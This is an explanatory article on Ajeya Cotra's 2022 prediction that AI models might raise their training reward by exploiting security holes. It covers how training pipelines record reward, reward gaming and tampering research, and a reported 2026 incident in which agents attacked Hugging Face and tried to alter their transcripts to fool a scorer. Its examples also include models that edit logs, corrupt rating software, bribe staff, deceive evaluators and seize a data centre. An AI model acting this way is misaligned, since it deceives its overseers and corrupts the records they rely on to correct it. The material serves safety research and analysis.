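# Ajeya Cotra's 2022 prediction that AI models might get reward by exploiting security vulnerabilities

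## How a model in training receives its reward

In July 2022 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, published *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, an essay on how ordinary training methods could lead to AI systems taking control from people. Companies train AI models by assigning a number, the reward, to what a model does, and then adjusting the model so that it earns more. Cotra argued that a capable enough model might raise its reward by exploiting security weaknesses in the computers and procedures that record it, without doing the work the reward is meant to measure. The best test of this prediction so far came in July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

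According to 80,000 Hours, Cotra had worked on AI research and strategy since 2018 and in 2024 led technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). She left after more than nine years, she writes in Good Bones, and since January 2026 has worked at METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Her METR staff page lists her field as threat modelling and risk assessment for such loss of control.

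The prediction depends on where rewards come from and where companies keep them. A language model starts as a program that predicts text. In Cotra's account, it then learns to imitate what people do at a computer, and after that it goes through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Her colleague Holden Karnofsky describes this last process for lay readers in the Cold Takes post *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*. The system receives a task, tries something, gets information about how well it did, and adjusts itself to do more of what worked. After enough rounds it becomes good at the task. Karnofsky adds that nobody then really knows how or why, since developers mostly cannot look inside the system to follow its reasoning. They have to judge the system by its output.

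### One coding task from start to finish

Suppose engineers take a real software project with a known fault and ask a model to fix it. The project includes tests, which are small programs that check whether the software works correctly. A few fail because of the fault, and the rest pass.

For this work, engineers connect the model to tools, so that its output can run a command or edit a file and the result comes back as its next input. A model set up this way is called an agent, and it works inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that holds a copy of the project and is meant to keep any damage from spreading. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a technical report on a model of that name, describes a typical arrangement in which the agent moves around the project, runs commands, edits files, and has at most 200 turns before it must submit its solution.

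An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the task description to the submission. Cotra divides it into timesteps, each with an observation, an action, a new observation and sometimes a reward. She assumes that training pushes the model to maximise the sum of its rewards up to the end of the episode, with later rewards discounted. While the agent works, the surrounding software records its actions and their results in a transcript, which a person or another program may read later.

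The attempt then goes to a scorer, which is whatever judges it and gives it a score. For the coding task, the scorer is a program that runs the tests on the repaired code. In the simplest scheme, the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 if any test fails, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Other schemes give partial credit. *InfiX-V1* (2026) begins by rewarding partial progress on a repair, provided that everything that worked before still works.

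In the last step, the update, the training program uses the score to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that whatever earned a good score becomes more likely. Many current methods do this by comparing several attempts at the same task. For example, if a model makes eight attempts at a repair and two pass, the update makes the choices in those two more likely and the choices in the other six less likely. If all eight had failed, or all eight had passed, the model would have learned nothing about which approach to prefer, a point that Barber and Denain make in an FAQ for the research group Epoch AI on training environments.

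A coding episode may contain dozens of actions, and often a single score covers all of them. In the training of *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a model for scientific work, each session receives one final reward, and every eligible passage the model wrote gets the same credit. The reward therefore doesn't distinguish the command that fixed the bug from a useless one, or from one the engineers would have objected to if they had seen it.

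### The reward process as a chain

The reward process consists of the people, software and records that produce and store the reward. For the coding task, it has five steps.

| Step | What happens | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The agent runs commands and edits files | The sandbox and the machine under it |
| Log | Software records the commands and their results | Logging code and storage |
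| Scorer | Tests run on the finished code, or a model or person reads the result or the transcript | Test files, a grading machine, a judge |
| Stored number | A program or person enters the score against the attempt | A record on a computer, and whoever has permission to change it |
| Update | The training program reads the number and adjusts the weights | Training software, processors, the engineers in charge |

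Every step in giving a model its reward runs on ordinary computers or depends on people, and usually both. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's system. A worker program receives a task and obtains a sandbox, and the model alternates between thinking and using tools. When the model stops, the trainer extracts its changes to the code and applies them in a second sandbox used only for grading. Tests there produce the reward, which goes to the program that updates the model. In two weeks the system created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs, with up to 11,858 running at once. They ran on a cluster of machines shared with other work at the company.

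The parts of this process can run in different places. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) ran its sandboxes on one cluster and its trainer on cloud servers, connected over a network.

Yan and colleagues openly report faults in their system of the kind found in any large piece of software. Of 500 reference solutions, which should all pass, 15 received different verdicts depending on the test conditions, so identical code could earn different rewards. For two tasks, an empty solution passed, so a model could have earned full reward for doing nothing, but a check before training found and removed both tasks. An earlier build could report a failed command as successful, and the surviving records do not show how often this happened.

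In one live check, all six sandboxes labelled as cut off from the internet could reach it. In another, an unrelated program on the cluster could run commands inside someone else's sandboxes, and the team notes that anyone with such access to a grading sandbox could change its files and the reward. That is a security vulnerability, a flaw in software or procedure that lets someone do what they are not authorised to do. The team has since closed both gaps, though it does not claim protection against a malicious program on the same machines. None of these findings involved a model trying to raise its score. They are one company's engineering faults, but they make it hard to treat the reward as separate from the world the model acts in.

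When a scorer judges an attempt by reading a log of it, anything that changes the log can also change the reward, so the log deserves as much attention as the scorer. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, points out that a reward computed from an inaccurate log gives credit for work that never happened.

### Human and automatic scoring

Cotra's essay assumes a training method she calls human feedback on diverse tasks, or HFDT, in which a model practises many kinds of work and people's judgement of the results is essential. Human feedback alone suits questions with no single right answer, such as Lambert's example of a request to explain opportunity cost. A good reply has to be clear, accurate, complete and helpful, and no simple program can check for that. People therefore judge a sample of answers, and engineers train a second model, the reward model,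 to predict how people would judge many more answers than they could read.

Automatic scoring replaces the learned judge with a program that checks the model's answer. If the task is to add up the prime numbers below 20, the program awards 1 for 77 and 0 for anything else. If the task is to write a function, the program runs it on known inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones. Training on these scores is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes preference tuning as training a model's taste against a learned judge, and verifiable rewards as training its judgement against a program.

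In practice, rewards combine human judgment with automatic measures, as they did in Cotra's scenario. A model that writes software might earn reward for how fast its code runs, for avoiding bugs that a compiler or a reviewer would catch, and for what human evaluators think of the code's style. Evaluators could also defer entirely to an automatic measure, such as the score in a game. Cotra compares this to an employee whose standing depends on the opinion of a boss who relies heavily on sales figures.

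Scoring has become much more automated since 2022. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describing training against automatically verifiable rewards as the major new stage that developers added in 2025. Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people at AI laboratories and at the firms that supply them with training tasks, say the scorer is typically automated, either a unit test or a language model that judges the attempt against a written list of criteria. *InfiX-V1* describes scoring mathematics by checking whether answers are equivalent, code by running tests in a sandbox, and longer agent tasks by combining specialised checking programs with graders that assess the whole attempt. Lambert notes that developers still use large amounts of human feedback in models trained heavily on verifiable rewards. People also write the tasks and tests and are supposed to check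 them, though one of Barber and Denain's interviewees worried about whether hired task-writers were quietly handing that job to language models.

This shift matters for Cotra's prediction because human judges and test suites fail differently. Flattery and confident errors can sway a human judge, and much of the 2022 essay is about models that tell their evaluators what they want to hear. Flattery has no effect on a test suite, but the suite is a set of files on a machine, which can be wrong or can change. A language model that grades transcripts is vulnerable in both ways, since it can misjudge what it reads and the agent it is grading wrote much of the text.

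### High scores without the intended work

Researchers use three overlapping terms for what goes wrong. Specification gaming means meeting a stated objective literally while defeating its purpose. Reward hacking is the broad term for getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Reward tampering is reward hacking that changes the reward process itself, or the records it reads, to get a higher score.

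Developers treat reward hacking as a routine and serious problem. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently said the most important quality of a training task is that it resists reward hacking. One said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved". A model might, for instance, copy the finished repair from the project's later history. The interviewees said that making a scorer robust takes many rounds of checking and remained a top priority even though models had got better at not cheating over the previous year.

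Some defences protect the scorer directly. The *Intern-S2-Preview* team warns that environments in which a model can run code expose "the reward channel" to leaked solutions and test tampering. It therefore keeps the reference solutions and the tests that determine the score out of the agent's workspace and gives them to the grading system only after the agent has finished, so editing the visible tests cannot directly change the score. At Amazon, Yan and colleagues exclude test-configuration files from the code they grade because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests.

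### What a model can know about its own training

An agent can stumble on a trick of this kind without knowing why it works, but it can't deliberately try to exploit the reward process without some understanding that the process exists. This understanding is part of situational awareness, which is a model's understanding that it is a model, how its developers train it and who evaluates it. Cotra treats situational awareness as a cluster of skills that come in degrees. She puts computer-controlled video game characters at the bottom, since they show no sign of awareness of anything outside the game. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had a little relevant knowledge but could not consistently predict a text describing its own design and training. Mice, dogs and schoolchildren rank higher. A dog can work out that stealing food is safer when nobody is looking, and a pupil knows a fair amount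 about how teachers mark.

Alex, the imaginary model in Cotra's scenario, comes to understand its rewards far better than a schoolchild would. She expected it to learn in detail how its rewards are produced and where they are stored, which she called a "mechanical process out in the physical world", and above all to understand the psychology of the people involved. She compared it to an English student who knows exactly how a professor's politics affect essay grades.

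Cotra describes several ordinary ways a model could learn about its own training. Each piece of human feedback shows it something about what evaluators notice and miss. Developers want an assistant that understands its own position, so they are likely to teach it that it is a machine learning model. A model that reads as well as a capable person can also learn from published descriptions of how such systems work. And Magma, the imaginary company that trains Alex, wants it to automate AI research, which includes writing automatic reward signals for other models and building the web pages where human evaluators enter their ratings.

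## What Cotra argued in July 2022

Cotra argued in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* that ordinary training would give Alex a reason to use what it knew about its training against its designers' wishes. Most of the essay concerns a fairly mild version of this, in which the model misleads the people who judge its work. A short and much more tentative appendix builds on the main argument to discuss models exploiting security vulnerabilities.

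### Three assumptions and a simplified story

Cotra asked what would happen if AI companies continued with the simplest training method that might work and took only the obvious precautions. She argued that AI systems would more likely than not take over from humanity if three assumptions all held.

Cotra's "racing forward" assumption is that companies try to build the most powerful models they can and do not pause before those models could defeat all of humanity. Under "HFDT scales far", human feedback on diverse tasks keeps working as models grow and tasks get harder, until it produces models that can do frontier scientific research by themselves. The "naive safety effort" assumption is that companies work hard to make models behave well from day to day but take only the most basic steps against a takeover.

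Cotra thought it plausible that HFDT would scale far, but she did not argue for it. She adopted the other two assumptions as a starting point without necessarily believing them. In her experience, conversations about AI takeover tended to turn to whether people would heed warning signs, or would build such powerful systems at all. The assumptions let her set aside those questions, which Karnofsky was to address in later posts about countermeasures.

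In the story, Magma trains Alex from scratch in one very large run. During this "lab" phase, Alex works only on Magma's servers, with downloaded copies of parts of the internet, and engineers can easily shut it down or go back to an earlier version. Magma then releases hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to do research in the outside world, and keeps training them on the results.

Cotra thought events were very unlikely to unfold in exactly this way. She often imagined the scenario taking place in the late 2020s, and she saw a more than 5% chance that transformative AI, which she defined as AI powerful enough to cause explosive progress in science and technology, would arrive within ten years. But she mainly expected slower progress, more specialised models, and training that continued through years of practical use, with no real division between lab and deployment. She believed her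 argument would still largely apply in that case.

### Why training would favour playing the training game

Magma tries to make Alex safe. Its engineers reward honest and helpful conduct and penalise harm and deceit. When they notice a fault, they add training cases that give Alex a chance to repeat it, or change how they score Alex's behaviour, and then test whether the fault has gone. Cotra expected Alex to eventually pass every safety test Magma could devise, so the training would have succeeded as far as anyone at Magma could tell.

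Cotra worried that the process rewards behaviour that looks good to the evaluators, which sometimes differs from behaviour that is good. If the evaluators believe something false, a model that agrees with them scores better than one that corrects them. She imagined the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s, when a truthful account of the solar system would have reduced its reward. Alex could also present itself as kinder or more hardworking than it was. Or it could improve results that people notice, such as the daily efficiency of a supply chain, while making rare but very costly shortages more likely.

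Cotra used "playing the training game" to mean knowingly doing what earns reward, even against the designers' intent. If a few training tasks give a higher score for dishonesty and Alex can recognise them, a policy of watching for those tasks earns more reward than a policy of always being honest. Magma could make the two policies earn the same only by removing every such task, and even then the rewards would not favour honesty. When Cotra wrote that Alex had an incentive to play the training game, she meant only that doing so would earn more reward. She also thought that training would produce a model that plays it, but that was a separate claim.

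She did not think this would cause much direct harm in the lab, since students, employees, advertisers and politicians often slightly distort the truth for their audiences too. She thought the danger would come after deployment, when people could no longer follow what the copies of Alex were doing. Alex might then get more reward by seizing the data centre, changing the recorded rewards and preventing anyone from changing them back. In the main text, Alex gets direct access to its reward only at this stage, but the appendix considers it getting that access during training.

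### The appendix on security holes

Up to this point Cotra had written as though particular people always controlled Alex's reward in the lab, either by giving it themselves or by writing the program that gave it. She dropped that simplification in Cold Takes' *Appendices* to the essay, under the heading "'Security holes' may also select against straightforward honesty".

Cotra starts with the servers that generate and record Alex's reward. She argues that the company's computers or procedures are likely to have weaknesses that Alex could exploit to bypass "official channels" for reward entirely. In the official channel set up by the designers, Alex does some work and an evaluator judges it. A model that bypasses this process can get a high reward for work that an evaluator with accurate information would have marked down.

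In one of Cotra's three examples, Alex gets access to the computer that logs its actions and sends the logs to evaluators. It could then edit the logs to make itself look more reasonable, helpful or intelligent, for instance by correcting a failed forecast once it knew what had happened. The evaluators would unknowingly base their scores on false records.

Alex might instead gain access to the website or software that contractors use to enter their scores. It could mislead them into entering a good rating, or change the software so that a bad rating went into the database as a good one.

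In the last example, Alex bribes a Magma employee to change Alex's rewards, offering either ideas that would get the employee promoted or help embezzling money from the company. This requires no flaw in any computer, so Cotra's idea of a security hole is broader than hacking and includes anyone who has permission to alter the record and a reason to misuse it.

The examples cover most of the reward process, from the log, the scorer and the stored number to the staff around them. None requires Alex to escape the lab. Cotra had set aside the possibility of an escape during training, although she considered it plausible and thought it made the real risk greater than in her story. Keeping a model off the internet does little to protect records on the company's own servers, and a model building web pages for Magma's evaluators would have legitimate work close to some of those records.

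### How sure she was

Cotra wrote that she was unsure whether or how often Alex would do such things in the lab. She considered them "more speculative than softer ways of playing to human biases", and gave two reasons why they might be uncommon.

One consideration was how people would react. Evaluators may not recognise flattery as a problem even when it is in plain view, but anyone who discovered altered scores would see a blatant and frightening breach. Magma might then retroactively give Alex a large negative reward, or begin a larger retraining project. Alex would probably foresee this. It might still alter the scores if it cared about short-term reward, but leave them alone if it cared about something further off.

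The other reason was that good opportunities to exploit vulnerabilities might be scarce, depending on Magma's security. Even where they existed, more "normal" ways of raising the score might consistently take less time or computing power. She expected even these normal ways to include a large amount of manipulation.

Cotra counted security holes as one more reason to expect Alex to play the training game. If Alex experimented with exploiting one even once and got away with it, the next update would strengthen whatever had motivated the attempt. People could discover the act later and penalise it, but that might not be enough to reverse the inclination. Cotra thought Alex was more likely to learn to avoid such acts only when people might find out and correct the score, and so to aim for the score that remained on record after all corrections. Similarly, she expected that penalising a failed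 attempt to seize power would make Alex more patient.

This appendix supports the main argument but is not essential to it. Even if no model ever exploited a security vulnerability to get reward, Cotra could still be right that training rewards milder forms of deception. If a model did exploit one, that would not show that a takeover was coming.

### Her advice on security

Cold Takes lists better computer security at AI companies among the measures that might help more than the naive safety effort. The aim is to make it harder for "moderately powerful" systems to gain unauthorised access to their rewards or gradients. Gradients are the adjustments that the training program calculates from the reward, so this advice also covers the update step, which none of her three examples involves. Cotra also suggested training AI systems to propose security improvements that people could check. Developers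 would have to make sure that the systems searching for flaws could not easily break out themselves.

Cotra made a modest claim for security, since she did not say it could hold back a system much more capable than its developers. She also listed quite different measures, such as teaching evaluators to resist manipulation and telling them to reward honest procedure ahead of good results. Companies could also study a model's internals to find out its motives, or have several different models monitor one another.

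### What kind of prediction this was

Cotra gave no date or probability for break-ins. She put the chance of transformative AI within ten years at more than 5%, and considered a takeover "more likely than not" if all three assumptions hold. In the comments on *Without specific countermeasures* at LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, she put her overall probability of doom from AI at about 25%.

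The prediction is also conditional on the model planning well and understanding its own training, and on the company having made only basic efforts at safety. If a developer thoroughly protected its reward process, as Cotra recommended, and then saw no break-ins, that would be little evidence against her prediction.

All this makes the prediction difficult to refute as a whole. A single break-in would show that she had described a real possibility, but it would be little evidence of how common the behaviour is. A long period without one would fit both her remark that openings may be rare and the possibility that a model was waiting for a better chance. One commenter thought Alex would not attempt a takeover until success was overwhelmingly likely, because it would lose little by waiting months or years but could lose everything if an attempt failed.

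Cotra recognised that the evidence could stay ambiguous for years. Researchers already had many examples of models raising their reward in unintended ways, most of them harmless and easy to correct. People who feared a takeover saw these examples as warnings, while others found the corrections reassuring. She also did not expect much from experiments on the models of 2022, because they lacked the creativity and situational awareness to play the training game. She compared researchers to aliens who learn that a human spaceship is coming and experiment on mice to work out whether humans are dangerous.

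Cotra described one kind of result that would change her view. Researchers would have to correctly predict, repeatedly and in different domains, a particular way that training would fail to produce the behaviour it rewarded. For example, they might reward a model for approaching red objects, predict that it would approach purple ones, and turn out to be right. She thought that anyone who expected a powerful model not to play the training game was claiming to understand a specific failure of this sort.

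A commenter called Shiroe found this discouraging and saw it as a sign of a gap between a theory-based safety movement and the experimental field of machine learning. Cotra replied that most of the technical work needed to reduce the risk was experimental, but she could not name a realistic test on existing models that would both change her mind substantially and seem fair to her critics.

That difficulty has eased as models have improved. Cotra reported in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face worked on ways to alter their own transcripts to fool an automated scorer.

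### Four claims, and how early readers reacted

Cotra made four claims in the appendix, with different degrees of confidence. Evidence can support or weaken parts of the 2022 argument even where it can't settle the whole.

| Claim | How firmly Cotra put it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Openings exist in the reward process | "Likely" | Thorough searches of real training systems that find none |
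| A model may find it worthwhile to use them | Unsure whether, or how often | Capable models that know of an opening, would gain from it and leave it alone |
| Success reinforces itself | It would, unless people discover and penalise it | Training runs in which rewarded break-ins do not become more frequent |
| Later penalties may not remove the motive | "May not be enough" in the text; probably not enough in a footnote | Penalised models that also behave well where nobody could catch them |

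The claim about vulnerabilities is the easiest to check because it concerns computers and procedures and doesn't depend on a theory of models' goals. The faults that Yan and colleagues found in Amazon's training system are direct evidence for it.

Readers in 2022 had more to say about whether a model would exploit security vulnerabilities than about whether it could. A commenter using the name Not Relevant thought that a model could learn reliable ways to do what people want, and that these would keep earning good rewards once it understood its situation. Reward and human wishes would then diverge only through operator error, cosmic rays or other "genuinely very rare events", and the commenter counted the cases in the security appendix among these. Cotra disagreed, but her reply was about manipulation. She wrote that evaluators' biases constantly push a model to tell them what they want to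 hear and to cover up small failings, so that in nearly every complex episode it could do slightly better by being less than fully candid. Not Relevant found this "pretty convincing". The exchange did not settle how often a model would exploit security vulnerabilities, which Cotra had said she did not know.

Another reader argued that a model trained to play Go has no reason to think about hacking the computer that runs the game, because it will do better if it spends its computation on winning within the rules. The reader later retracted the comment, but part of it matches Cotra's own remark that ordinary methods may take less effort than hacking. The argument is most persuasive for a narrow game that the model can win, and less so for Alex, whose ordinary work would include thinking about reward systems.

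In another comment, a reader pointed out that Alex could control its reward by controlling the data centre, or Magma itself, and asked why it would go on to the far harder and riskier project of controlling humanity. Cotra's answer in the essay is that people would try to retake the data centre and record a very negative reward, so Alex would have to defend the data centre. But someone who rejects that answer can still accept everything in the security appendix, and might even think break-ins more likely than she did, because they are an easier way than takeover to get the same reward.

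A commenter called TurnTrout asked why training would make a model value reward at all. Cotra replied that she was making a claim about behaviour and was agnostic about what the model would value. The claim that success reinforces itself fits this reply, since a training update can strengthen a habit whatever the model's reasons were.

The discussion of penalties was mainly about how far ahead Alex would look. PeterMcCluskey, another commenter, expected a company in a hurry to prefer quick training, which would produce a model concerned mainly with near-term results. Cotra answered that companies could have both speed and foresight by scoring each episode immediately with their best guess, then revising the score as they learned more about how the work had turned out. She thought this was a natural thing to do because it would make models better at long-range planning. She said it would also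 teach them to care about what their recorded scores would be months later.

Carl Shulman, whom Cotra credits with introducing her to many of the essay's key arguments, warned that a model trained on rewards that people revise after the fact may take an interest in editing all its past rewards to the maximum. Some developers hoped to stay safe by building models that care only about the task in front of them. Shulman argued that retroactive editing undermines this protection, because it gives even a model with a short task a reason to think about who will control its records in the future. In 2026 Cotra told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that rewarding cheating in some training tasks and penalising it in others is fragile, and that developers should try to remove the tasks that reward it.

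## How the prediction differs from ordinary reward hacking

Researchers had described most of the ideas in Cotra's prediction before July 2022. They had collected examples of agents that scored well without doing the intended task, defined the problem mathematically, and written about agents that change their own reward. People often call all of these overlapping ideas reward hacking. But an agent that drives a simulated boat in circles for points is weak evidence that a model would break into a server, so it matters which idea an experiment or incident bears on.

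### Gaming the objective

*Specification gaming* (2020), by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, describes a collection of about 60 examples of specification gaming. In a classic one, the boat-racing game Coast Runners, the designers wanted the agent to finish the race as quickly as possible, and to help it learn they also rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the track. The agent learned to go round in circles, hitting the same blocks over and over.

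The game allowed every move the agent made, and the score counter worked as written. The designers had rewarded the wrong thing, and could remove the agent's reason to circle by rewarding only the result of the race.

Better wording is often harder to find than that. In another of the 60 cases, engineers wanted a robot arm to put a red block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over. A fuller objective would also require the red block to be right side up and aligned with the blue one. Krakovna and colleagues note that a designer can easily miss one of these conditions. They also warn that a better learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would not, so precise objectives become more important as agents improve.

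They see no objective way to separate a bad surprise from a good one. The flipped block and move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol, were both unexpected solutions. People call the block a failure and the move a triumph because of what they wanted the systems to do.

Krakovna and colleagues had already made the link to computer security. They described a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a bug in the simulated physics. They compared its designers' mistaken assumption to how the designers of a real traffic-routing system might assume that it has no software bugs or security vulnerabilities for a clever agent to discover. Those designers would probably not state the assumption, because the possibility of such flaws would never have occurred to them.

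### A definition with two policies and four numbers

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions, under two measures. The true reward measures what people want, and the proxy reward is the imperfect substitute that the agent receives. The pair is hackable if there are two policies such that the proxy prefers one and the true reward prefers the other. In symbols, where J is the total reward a policy can expect:

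J_proxy(A) > J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) < J_true(B)

In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |
| B: clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |

Switching from policy B to policy A raises the robot's proxy reward by one point and lowers the true reward by one point. If the owner rewarded both the attic and the bedroom, and left out only the kitchen, the proxy would still be incomplete, but no change of policy could raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

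Small changes in the rooms' true values can make a safe proxy unsafe. Suppose the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the owner rewards cleaning each with 1. Skalse and colleagues show that this proxy is safe in their sense. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy is no longer safe, because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns more reward than cleaning only the kitchen (2 versus 1) but is worth less (2.5 versus 3).

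The definition is very strict. When Skalse and colleagues allow every possible policy, including those that choose actions at random, they find that two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same reward. More useful unhackable pairs exist when the agent has only a finite set of policies to choose from. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) still treats this definition as canonical but notes that it is strict. "Hackable" means only that some change of policy would raise one reward while lowering the other, and training may never find that change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) adds that a good definition should distinguish a reasonable proxy that goes wrong from a reward that clearly had nothing to do with the goal.

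Cotra's prediction fits the definition of reward hacking. Suppose honest work on a hard task earns a recorded score of 0.6 and a true reward of 0.6, while doing no work and altering the record earns a recorded score of 1 and a true reward of 0. Altering the record then ranks above honest work by recorded score but below it by true reward. The same four numbers could describe a model that did no useful work and passed a badly written test. Because the definition compares totals and ignores how a policy reached them, it includes break-ins but doesn't distinguish them from other reward hacking.

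### The corrupted reward channel

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, had modelled the gap between the two rewards in another way. In their model, every state of the world has a true reward between 0 and 1. The agent receives an observed reward, which may be a distorted version of it:

observed reward = C(state, true reward)

The corruption function C returns the true reward unchanged in a state where nothing is wrong. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so C returns 1 there whatever the true reward is.

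Everitt and colleagues describe the racing boat in the same way, with C raising the observed reward on the loop where the boat circles. Wireheading, in which an agent hijacks its reward channel and gives itself the maximum reward, is another case of the same problem. They set out to unify these errors. A design mistake, a broken sensor and a hijacked channel can look alike to an agent that learns only from the observed reward.

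They also proved that such an agent can't, in general, work out which rewards to trust. For any world, they constructed a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function cancels the change, so the agent observes the same rewards in both. If the agent observes a reward of 1 in the shower, the true reward may be 1 or 0. Baking cakes for a different reward doesn't help, because the cake reward could be the corrupt one. Any policy that does well in one world does correspondingly badly in its mirror, so every agent's worst-case shortfall in true reward is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

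This result assumes that every kind of corruption is possible. The agent can do better if it has other evidence about what people want, such as how they act, or if designers can guarantee that some states are free of corruption. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the lab where the agent was built could be one such state. Cotra's appendix, however, is about vulnerabilities in that same place, on the developer's own servers.

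### Tampering with the function, the feedback or the input

Two years later, Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, separated two problems that the earlier model had combined. They called it reward gaming when the agent exploits a mistake in the process that computes the reward, and reward tampering when the agent modifies that process.

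They illustrated the difference with a small grid game in which an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. Its reward is:

d × (diamonds in the area) + r × (rocks in the area)

At the start d is 1 and r is −1, because the user wants diamonds and no rocks. But both numbers are stored inside the game, and the agent can change the sign of either one by walking to a particular square. With one diamond and three rocks, the agent can earn at most 1 by doing what the user wants. If it first changes r to 1 and then pushes everything into the area, it earns 4, but the user gets three unwanted rocks along with the diamond.

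Everitt and Hutter call this tampering with the reward function, the rule or decision that turns what happened into a reward. In a more realistic example, they imagine a program that administers computer systems and finds a stored value that determines its reward. It raises the value, then locks the system so nobody can lower it.

An agent can also tamper with the feedback that trains a reward model. It could prevent a user from giving feedback, or manipulate the user into giving feedback that raises its reward without making the user better off. Or it can leave the reward function alone and feed it false information by tampering with its input. Everitt and Hutter's examples include an agent that glues a picture in front of its camera, and a self-driving car that stops driving once it finds a bug that makes it appear to have arrived.

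Their three categories fit Cotra's three routes fairly well, though none fits exactly. Editing the log that evaluators read is input tampering, because the evaluators may be judging a false record soundly. But if the company then uses that judgement to train a reward model, the false log also corrupts the feedback, and the error will affect the scores of other attempts.

Cotra's scenario of exploiting the rating software includes two different acts. Misleading contractors into entering a good score is feedback tampering. Changing the software so that it stores a bad rating as a good one is harder to classify. If the stored rating is itself the reward, the software is part of the reward function, but if it is used to train a reward model, the rating is feedback. Everitt and colleagues' 2017 description of a corrupted channel fits this second act more naturally, because the person judges correctly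 but the software stores a different rating.

Bribing an employee to change the rewards is closest to tampering with the reward function, which Everitt and Hutter define broadly enough to include decisions made by people. But the agent doesn't change the function itself; it persuades someone to misuse the access they already have. Everitt and Hutter's categories depend on which part of the process changes, while Cotra's examples depend on who has access to it.

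### Schneier's AI hackers

The Belfer Center published the security specialist Bruce Schneier's essay *The Coming AI Hackers* in 2021, fifteen months before Cotra's. Schneier defines a hack as something a system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated, and applies the idea to tax codes, financial markets and sports as well as computers.

Schneier distinguishes an AI system that people instruct to hack from one that hacks inadvertently while pursuing some other goal. The inadvertent kind seemed more dangerous to him because people might never know it had happened. His examples include several cases of specification gaming. In one, a programmer rewarded a robot vacuum cleaner for not hitting its bumper sensors, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no sensors on the back. The essay's summary describes AI hacking as a generalisation of specification gaming.

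Schneier also discusses Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Engineers who write such software know they are cheating. The shorter *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021), on Schneier on Security, argues that an AI might find the same trick without understanding that it was cheating, because it "won't have a conception of the box".

Cotra's Alex differs from the AI systems Schneier anticipated because it knows who evaluates it and what they would object to. Schneier expected AI systems to exploit vulnerabilities nobody had told them to look for, but his essay does not describe a model that understands its own training and targets the records of its reward.

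Schneier's broad definition also groups together acts that most people would treat very differently. It covers the companies that used Irish and Dutch subsidiaries to reduce their taxes, and the Chinese military hackers who broke into the credit-reporting company Equifax in 2017 and took data on 147 million people. Both exploited something the designers had overlooked, but the companies stayed within tax law, while the hackers had no permission to enter Equifax's network.

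### What an authorisation boundary adds

Cotra's prediction involves the same question of permission. An authorisation boundary separates what a person or program may do from what it may not. Companies enforce these boundaries with passwords, file permissions and separate machines, and sometimes only with an instruction. A model that changes its stored score without permission crosses such a boundary, whereas the boat never reached one.

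Developers can often deal with gaming by writing a better objective, but this does little against a model that can overwrite its score. Suppose a scorer gives a poor piece of work 0.3, and the model can replace the stored number with 1. If the developers made the scorer more accurate and the same work received 0.25, the model could still replace that number with 1. In the notation of the 2017 model, the corruption function returns 1 for every input.

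Skalse and colleagues call the distinction between gaming and tampering "somewhat imprecise" because a reward function could, in principle, prohibit every form of tampering, provided that the effects of tampering show up in the states it evaluates. For example, a designer could include "the score database is unchanged" in the objective and heavily penalise any violation.

Whether this objection holds depends on which part of the process the agent can reach. A penalty for editing logs may work if the agent cannot alter the scorer and the scorer has its own reliable copy of the logs. But Everitt and Hutter point out that a reward function cannot punish an agent that has already replaced it. A rule against tampering can therefore be enforced only if the reward function is secure and the violation can be detected. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra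 imagines Alex finding a flaw through knowledge of computer hardware that Alex is fairly confident no engineer at Magma has. A general rule against altering scores would forbid using that flaw, but nobody would know where to look for a breach.

Security also has limits. Perfect file permissions would not have stopped the boat from circling, and Everitt and Hutter doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward function will keep working indefinitely as agents become more capable.

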